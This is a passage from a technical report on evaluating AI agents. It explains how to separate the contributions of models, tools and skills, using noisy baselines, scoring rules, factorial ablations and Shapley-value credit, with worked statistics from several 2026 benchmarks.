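There is also some evidence of real losses. The researchers picked out pairs that showed a loss on some runs, then checked the same pairs on runs they had set aside. The average loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9, but the 95% interval for the remaining loss, 2.7 to 16.8 points, excludes zero. Some skills may have hurt some agents, or a temporary fault may have affected several runs in the same condition.

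#### Using the baseline to decide when to load a skill

A noisy baseline also causes problems when a developer uses it to decide which skills to keep. One simple rule leaves out a skill when the agent already succeeds in at least 80% of its attempts without it. When Zhang and Long applied this rule to the recorded runs, it appeared to beat always loading skills by 2.9 points. They then shuffled the labels, which removes any real effect of skills, and the rule still appeared to gain 4.5 points.

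The rule looks good because it uses the same lucky results twice, first to decide whether to drop the skill and then to compute the score. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 70% of the time, with or without the skill. It will pass three baseline attempts in a row 34% of the time. When it does, the rule drops the skill and the recorded score is 100%, although the agent's real success rate is still 70%. This adds about 10 points to the expected score. On runs not used in the decision, the rule gained 0.1 points, with an interval from −0.7 to +0.9.

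*Beyond Gain* avoids this particular error by measuring its "unaided capability score" (mentioned in the first section) on a separate set of questions.

### When the scoring rule changes the gain

*SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou et al., 2026) tests eight models on 842 tasks, with and without a skill, and runs them all in OpenHands. Another model judges each result against a list of checks. A task's loose score is the share of checks the agent passes, while strict scoring gives credit only if the agent passes them all. The table shows the strongest and weakest models on these measures.

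| Model and scoring | Without skill (%) | With skill (%) | Gain (points) | Normalised gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, strict | 21.7 | 40.9 | 19.2 | 25 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strict | 6.8 | 12.6 | 5.8 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, loose | 79.8 | 85.7 | 5.9 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, loose | 64.3 | 70.0 | 5.7 | 16 |

Li, Zhou and colleagues conclude from the strict scores that stronger models use skills far better. But under loose scoring the two models gain almost the same number of points, and under strict scoring both nearly double their success rate. Much of the difference in strict gains could come from the scoring rule.

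A sample of 100 tasks had about eight of these checks per task. If an agent passes each check independently with probability $p$, it passes all eight with probability $p^8$. Opus's loose score rose from 0.798 to 0.857, which by this formula predicts a rise in its strict score from 16% to 29%. Haiku's loose score rose from 0.643 to 0.700, which predicts a rise from only 3% to 6%. A similar gain on individual checks therefore raises the strict score much more for the model that starts higher. Real checks are not independent, and Opus gained more than this calculation predicts, so it may also be somewhat better at following skills.

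The strict gain still matters to a buyer who needs work with no errors, but it is weaker evidence of a model's ability to use instructions. SkillsBench also shows no simple tendency for stronger models to gain more. GLM 5.1 started at 32.7% and gained 25.7 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 started at 45.7% and gained 8.4.

Li, Zhou and colleagues wrote their checks in a way that probably increases all the gains. They ran an agent on each task with and without the skill, and a model drafted checks from the differences between the two runs. Two experts then edited the drafts. This method favours requirements that the skill introduces, so an agent without the skill may lose credit for taking a reasonable approach that differs from the skill's.

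### Chosen skills, installed skills and forbidden skills

In practice, nobody picks the right skill for each task in advance. The agent has to choose from the names and descriptions of all the skills its user has installed. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes to measure the effect of this choice with three conditions: no skill, skills chosen by a person, and a library from which the agent chooses for itself. If the skills chosen by a person added 20 points and the library added 8, the agent would have lost 12 points by failing to find the right skill or picking a wrong one.

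The paper describes the design but has no results yet. The design crosses the three conditions with four harnesses, 11 models, and memory of earlier successes switched on or off. Memory matters because an agent that has a record of solving a task may no longer need the skill.

Dong and colleagues also fix a set of tools for each task and give every harness equivalent ones. They explain that skills would otherwise seem less useful in a harness with better built-in tools, because the agent would need the skills less. This is the replacement problem from the previous section. Fixing the tools removes it from comparisons between harnesses but doesn't measure how much the tools replace the skills.

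The suite has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology. The researchers plan to estimate uncertainty by resampling the tasks, and four tasks allow just 35 different samples. Even with more than 3,000 runs, the results will be weak evidence about other kinds of tasks.

Another way to create a baseline is to leave the skill installed and tell the agent not to use it. Geng, He and colleagues (2026) do this in *Agent Skills Matter*, a study of whether outsiders can reconstruct private skills. They put an instruction such as "Do not use any skills" before the task and call the result "skill-disabled". This is convenient for someone who can send requests to an agent but cannot change what is installed.

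An agent told not to use any skills may still see the skill's name and description, which can contain a useful hint. It may also disobey, or the instruction may change its behaviour in other ways. In the AutoTIR experiment earlier in the report, a prompt that forbade tools also seemed to make the model write much less. An instruction against "any skills" would also rule out the harness's built-in skills, so the comparison could remove more than the skill under test.

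The results from Geng and colleagues show how much may depend on this baseline. On spreadsheet tasks in the OpenCode harness, GLM-5.2 scored 72.3% with the skill disabled and 92.7% with it enabled. In another harness, Hermes, it scored 79.8% and 84.7%. The gain was about four times as large in OpenCode, partly because the disabled score was 7.5 points lower there. Some of that 7.5-point difference could come from how the agent reacted to the instruction. Running the same tasks with the skill uninstalled would show how much.

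### The missing combination

Some benchmarks change the tools together with the skill. *FinSkillBench* (2026), which tests agents on investment tasks, says it holds tools fixed, but its no-skill condition also withholds the finance tools, such as those that compute a risk report or optimise a portfolio. These tools come in the same package as the written instructions, so the result can be a fair estimate of what the whole package adds. It cannot show how much of the gain comes from the instructions, because an agent with the finance tools and no instructions might do nearly as well.

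A search of recent preprints found no benchmark that tests the same skills with and without tools. *XSkill* reports three of the four combinations of skills and tools but omits skills without tools, so readers cannot calculate the interaction between the two from its figures.

Removing the terminal from SkillsBench's agents would not fill this gap, because many of the benchmark's graders check for a file that a text-only model cannot create. On those tasks, the measured gain from a skill would be zero however good its advice.

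## How can an ablation separate the model, its tools and its skills?

To separate the contributions of the model, its tools and its skills, an evaluator has to run the combinations that most benchmarks leave out, with each combination as one arm of the experiment. The spreadsheet example needs at least four arms: the model alone, the model with a shell, the model with the auditing skill, and the model with both. The arms should differ only in the parts under study, which takes some preparation.

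### A procedure

1. Name the use that the estimate is for. If accountants will use the auditing skill with a shell, the number that matters most is what the skill adds to an agent that has a shell. An evaluator who also wants to know what the model does alone needs an arm without tools, and has to describe the conditions in that arm.

2. Choose a toolset that the model uses competently. Run a few tasks with the tools and read the transcripts. If the model can't produce the required call format, or ignores what the tools return, fix the interface first. Otherwise the experiment will measure the faulty interface.

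3. Tune the prompt of every arm with equal effort. Try the same number of prompts for each arm on practice tasks, keep the best one, and run the experiment on new tasks. Stephanie Jarmak warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that one design may get hundreds of trials while the baseline gets a single default setting. Using identical wording everywhere is a simpler alternative, but the wording may suit one arm better than another.

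4. Match the budgets. Give each arm the same limits on tokens, time and attempts, and record what it actually uses, because equal limits do not produce equal use, as Zhou and colleagues found. Jarmak also recommends an arm in which the plain model may retry. In the spreadsheet example, the model alone solves 30% of the tasks. If two attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on $1 - 0.7^2 = 51\%$ of them. Real attempts at the same task tend to fail together, so the true figure would be lower, and the agent would need some way to notice that its first attempt had failed.

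5. Confirm from the logs what each arm could call and what it did call. Jarmak describes a task on which an agent took 41 turns without once using the tool under test. Both arms had in effect received the same treatment, so Jarmak dropped the task from the comparison. That makes sense for estimating what using the tool adds, but an evaluator who wants the effect of offering the tool should keep such tasks. Either way, the rule has to be in place before anyone sees the scores.

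6. Cross the tools with the skills by running all four combinations. In the arm that has the skill but no tools, paste the skill's text into the prompt.

7. Repeat the runs and report intervals. Jarmak suggests at least three runs per arm. Use the same tasks in every arm and compare the arms task by task, because a task that is hard in one arm is usually hard in the others.

The benefit of comparing task by task can be large. If $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances of the task scores in two arms, the variance of the average difference over $n$ tasks is

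$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{s_x^2 + s_y^2 - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,y)}{n}$$

Suppose both arms run on the same 100 tasks, each solves about half, and their results have a correlation of 0.6 across tasks. If an evaluator treats the arms as independent, the standard error of the difference in their success rates is 7.1 percentage points. Comparing the arms task by task reduces it to 4.5 points with no additional runs.

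### Removing one part at a time

Many developers build the complete agent, remove one part, and report the fall in the score as that part's contribution, without testing the other combinations of parts. Jarmak explains that this result holds only for the configuration they started with. For example, a search tool may help only because another component summarises its long output. Removing the search tool shows what it adds when the summariser is present, but not what it would add to an agent without one.

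*Harness^2* (2026) provides a numerical example. Its improved harness scored 80.8 on a set of office, coding and web tasks, compared with 72.4 for the original harness. The score fell by 5.3 points without the skills, 3.7 without the scripts and 1.5 without the prompt components. These losses add up to 10.5 points, although the whole improvement was only 8.4. If the parts help one another, each removal also takes away some of the benefit of the parts that remain, and the sum counts that benefit more than once. (The excess of 2.1 points might also be chance.)

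The researchers did not improve the harness again after each removal. A team that never had the skills might have written better scripts to make up for them, so the 5.3 points may overstate what the skills would be worth to such a team.

### A full design with three tools

A factorial design tests every combination of the parts. Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Augmented Agents for Lean Formalization*, used one to study how GPT-5.2 translates mathematical statements from ordinary language into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. They used 400 graduate-level theorems and three kinds of tool:

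- a translator, which is a smaller model trained on Lean that supplies a first draft;
- feedback from the Lean compiler, which reports errors in the code;
- search, which looks up names and definitions in Lean's mathematical library or on the web.

A translation counts as faithful if it compiles and passes checks by both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro that it keeps the original's meaning.

| Translator | Feedback | Search | Faithful translations (%) |
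|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 19.75 |
| Yes | No | No | 24.50 |
| No | No | Yes | 33.00 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 36.00 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 58.75 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 60.50 |
| No | Yes | No | 61.25 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 62.00 |

The main effect of a tool is the average score of the four arms that have it minus the average of the four that don't. Feedback has a main effect of 32.3 points, with a 95% interval from 28.7 to 35.9. Search adds 6.8 points (3.6 to 10.0) and the translator 0.9 (−2.1 to 4.0).

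These are averages, and the effects of search and the translator depend strongly on whether the agent has compiler feedback. Search adds 12.4 points without feedback but only 1.2 with it, an interaction of −11.1 points. The translator adds 3.9 points without feedback and subtracts 2.0 with it, an interaction of −5.9 points. Search and the translator hardly change each other's effects.

The overlap between search and feedback is unsurprising, because many searches query the same Lean installation that produces the error messages. An agent that misremembers a name can either look it up or try compiling the code and read the error. The logs support this explanation, since agents with feedback called the compiler 27% to 30% less often when they also had search.

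In the 384 problems with complete logs, the agent with all three tools called the translator 112 times, so it requested a draft on at most 29% of them. The translator's small main effect therefore measures the benefit of making it available to a model that often didn't call it. The drafts could still help a model that reads them.

Zhang, Gallardo and colleagues gave all the agent arms the same role description and general instructions and changed only the list of tools, so that no arm got better advice than another. However, the shared instructions name the compiler tool, followed by "if available", so agents without the tool still read about it.

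#### Is the empty arm really empty?

The researchers did not run the agent with all three tools removed. They instead used GPT-5.2's score from ordinary single answers, arguing that an agent loop with no tools "conceptually reduces to" a single answer.

That argument assumes the loop has no effect of its own. But a model in a loop can review its draft, and the full agent had up to 24 steps. It also had a tool for writing the Lean file, which belongs to none of the three groups and so presumably remained in all seven agent arms. The loop may therefore account for part of the 4.75-point difference between the empty arm and the arm with only the translator. In *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, an agent framework with its tools disabled scored 4.5 points higher than a direct answer.

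Suppose a loop without tools would score 5 points higher than the single answer. Each main effect is the difference between two four-arm averages, so it would fall by a quarter of that, or 1.25 points. Feedback would still add about 31 points and search 5.6, while the translator's effect would go from slightly positive to slightly negative. The interactions would change more because the empty arm has twice the weight in them. The interaction between feedback and search, for example, would shrink from −11.1 to −8.6.

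The equation is therefore an unjustified assumption, though it does not affect the main conclusion about feedback. Running the loop without tools on the same 400 theorems would have shown whether it holds.

The paper's summary also compares results from two different models, which the factorial design was meant to avoid. It reports that the agent raises the share of faithful translations from 28.0% to 60.5%, but the 28.0% is for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 60.5% is for GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.2 alone, the share rises from 19.75% to 60.5%.

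### Separating tool access from tool training

Even a full factorial design uses one set of weights, so it can show what a model gains from having tools during the test, but not how earlier training with tools changed the model. Separating the two effects requires a model trained without tools, the twin described in the first section.

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (also listed as *Do Multimodal Agents Really Benefit from Tool Use?*). They studied two agents, Thyme and DeepEyesV2, that answer questions about images and can write and run code to crop a picture or do a calculation. In one example, an agent asked what a glove in a photograph was made of wrote code that only displayed the same photograph again, and then answered. A model without tools answered correctly on its first try.

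Guo and colleagues compared each agent with two controls. One was the same agent with a prompt that forbids code and asks for reasoning in text. The other was a text-only model. They trained it from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on material from the same source pool as DeepEyesV2, after another model had rewritten the worked examples without tool calls.

The first control alone cannot show whether a lower score comes from the missing tools or from what training with tools did to the model's work in text. The text-only model helps to separate the two because it never learned to rely on tool calls, so it shows roughly what the same material can teach without them. Writing $w_{\text{text}}$ for its weights,

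$$\text{effect of access} = f(w_{\text{tool}}, T) - f(w_{\text{tool}}, \varnothing)$$

$$\text{effect of tool training} = f(w_{\text{tool}}, \varnothing) - f(w_{\text{text}}, \varnothing)$$

The table applies these definitions to some of DeepEyesV2's results. TreeBench tests detailed understanding of photographs, ChartQA has questions about charts, and the other two benchmarks have math problems with diagrams.

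| Benchmark | With tools (%) | Tools forbidden (%) | Text-only model (%) | Effect of access | Effect of tool training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TreeBench | 41.5 | 33.1 | 42.2 | +8.4 | −9.1 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 83.3 | 83.4 | +4.8 | −0.1 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.6 | 51.6 | +3.6 | −3.0 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 43.1 | 46.3 | −5.3 | −3.2 |

On TreeBench, the agent scores 8.4 points lower with its tools switched off, but the text-only model scores slightly higher than the agent with tools. The tools therefore seem mainly to make up for a weakness that the training created. On ChartQA, the agent without tools and the text-only model score almost the same, and the tools appear to add nearly 5 points over either score. On WeMath, the agent scores higher without its tools, and the text-only model scores higher still.

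In a further test, Guo and colleagues kept the code that the agent had written but replaced its output with a blank, then let the agent answer. On ChartQA, the agent scored 87.1%, a point less than with the real output. Most of the tools' apparent benefit there may therefore come from writing the code, or from avoiding the prompt that forbids it, and little from running it. On TreeBench, the agent scored 39.0% with blank output, compared with 33.1% when it could not write code. These figures may understate the value of the output, because code that the agent wrote after seeing an earlier result could still contain information from that result.

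Across all the benchmarks, 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with its tools were also solved by at least one of the two controls. For Thyme, the share was 96.0%. Guo and colleagues conclude that these agents have learned the pattern of calling tools more reliably than how to benefit from them. The shares somewhat favor the controls, because either one could match a success, perhaps by luck. They also leave out problems that the agents got wrong because of their tools.

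Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the text-only model does not exactly match DeepEyesV2. They trained it on 53,000 of DeepEyesV2's 65,000 worked examples, with explanations written by a different model. For reinforcement learning, they kept 30,000 of 82,000 questions, those the model sometimes but not always got right, which are often the most useful for training. The "effect of tool training" in the table therefore includes the effects of all these differences, and small values such as the 3 points on MathVerse could come from the choice of data. The text-only model is a weaker comparison for Thyme, which has its own training process.

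### Dividing the credit

The share of the total gain credited to the skill and to the tools can depend on whether the evaluator adds each part alone or removes it from the complete agent. In *CTIFoundry*, the scores were 0.610 with neither the skill nor the typed tools, 0.672 with the skill, 0.746 with the typed tools and 0.829 with both. Adding the skill alone raised the score by 0.062 and adding the typed tools alone raised it by 0.136, for a sum of 0.198, which is less than the total gain of 0.219. Removing the skill from the complete agent lowered the score by 0.083 and removing the typed tools lowered it by 0.157, for a sum of 0.240, which is more than the total gain.

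One solution is to average each part's gain over both orders of adding them. The skill adds 0.062 if it comes before the typed tools and 0.083 if it comes after them:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{(0.672 - 0.610) + (0.829 - 0.746)}{2} = 0.0725$$

$$\text{tools} = \frac{(0.746 - 0.610) + (0.829 - 0.672)}{2} = 0.1465$$

The two shares add up to exactly 0.219 because the method splits the interaction of 0.021 equally between the skill and the tools. The tools' share, 0.1465, is the credit for replacing a shell with typed tools.

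Game theorists call this average the Shapley value, and it works for any number of parts. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) applies it to modules such as planning and reflection, and *AgentSHAP* (2025) applies it to individual tools. An exact calculation for $n$ parts requires $2^n$ arms, which would mean 256 arms for the seven typed tools in *CTIFoundry* plus the skill. *AgentSHAP* reduces the number of arms by estimating the values from a sample of combinations.

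The average is a fair way to share credit, but a deployer needs to know the skill's gain with the tools they have. A deployer with the typed tools will gain 0.083 from the skill and one with only the shell will gain 0.062, so neither will gain the average of 0.0725. The gap is larger on the ATD task, where the skill added 0.400 with the typed tools and 0.033 with the shell, so the average of about 0.22 would mislead both deployers.

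A tool can have a positive average effect but lower a particular agent's score. In the Lean study, averaging over all six orders gives the translator a credit of 1.2 points. But for an agent that already has feedback and search, adding the translator lowers the score from 62.0% to 60.5%. That loss is only six theorems and may be chance, but the result gives no reason to add the translator to that agent.

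In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) tested all 32 combinations of five agent components on HotpotQA questions with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Reflection, a prompt that asks the agent to evaluate its own work after each step, had an average value of +0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. But when Liu added it to an agent that had only tools, the score fell from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten repetitions. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the same addition raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441, though Liu ran that test only once.

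Liu also fitted a model in which each component adds or subtracts a fixed amount. It explained 92% of the variation between the 32 scores, and Liu infers that developers can judge each component separately. The good fit probably reflects the very large effect of tools, which separates nearly all the high scores from the low ones. The fit is little help to a developer who already has tools and is deciding whether to add reflection.

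### Reporting the result

A deployer therefore needs to know the gain for a stated configuration more than how much of it each component contributed. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends that an evaluation of a component state what the component changes in the agent's support, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. The evaluation should also name the model, because the gain can vary between models. When Cheng, Li and colleagues replaced the shell with the typed tools and the skill, the average score rose by 0.19 to 0.28, depending on which of four models ran the agent.

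An evaluator can fit the essential facts into one sentence, including how uncertain the result is. For the skill in *CTIFoundry*, it could read:

Adding the skill raised gpt-5.4's average score on nine threat-analysis tasks from 0.746 to 0.829, with no published uncertainty interval for the gain. The model ran in the mini-swe-agent harness with seven typed tools and a limit of 20 steps per question.
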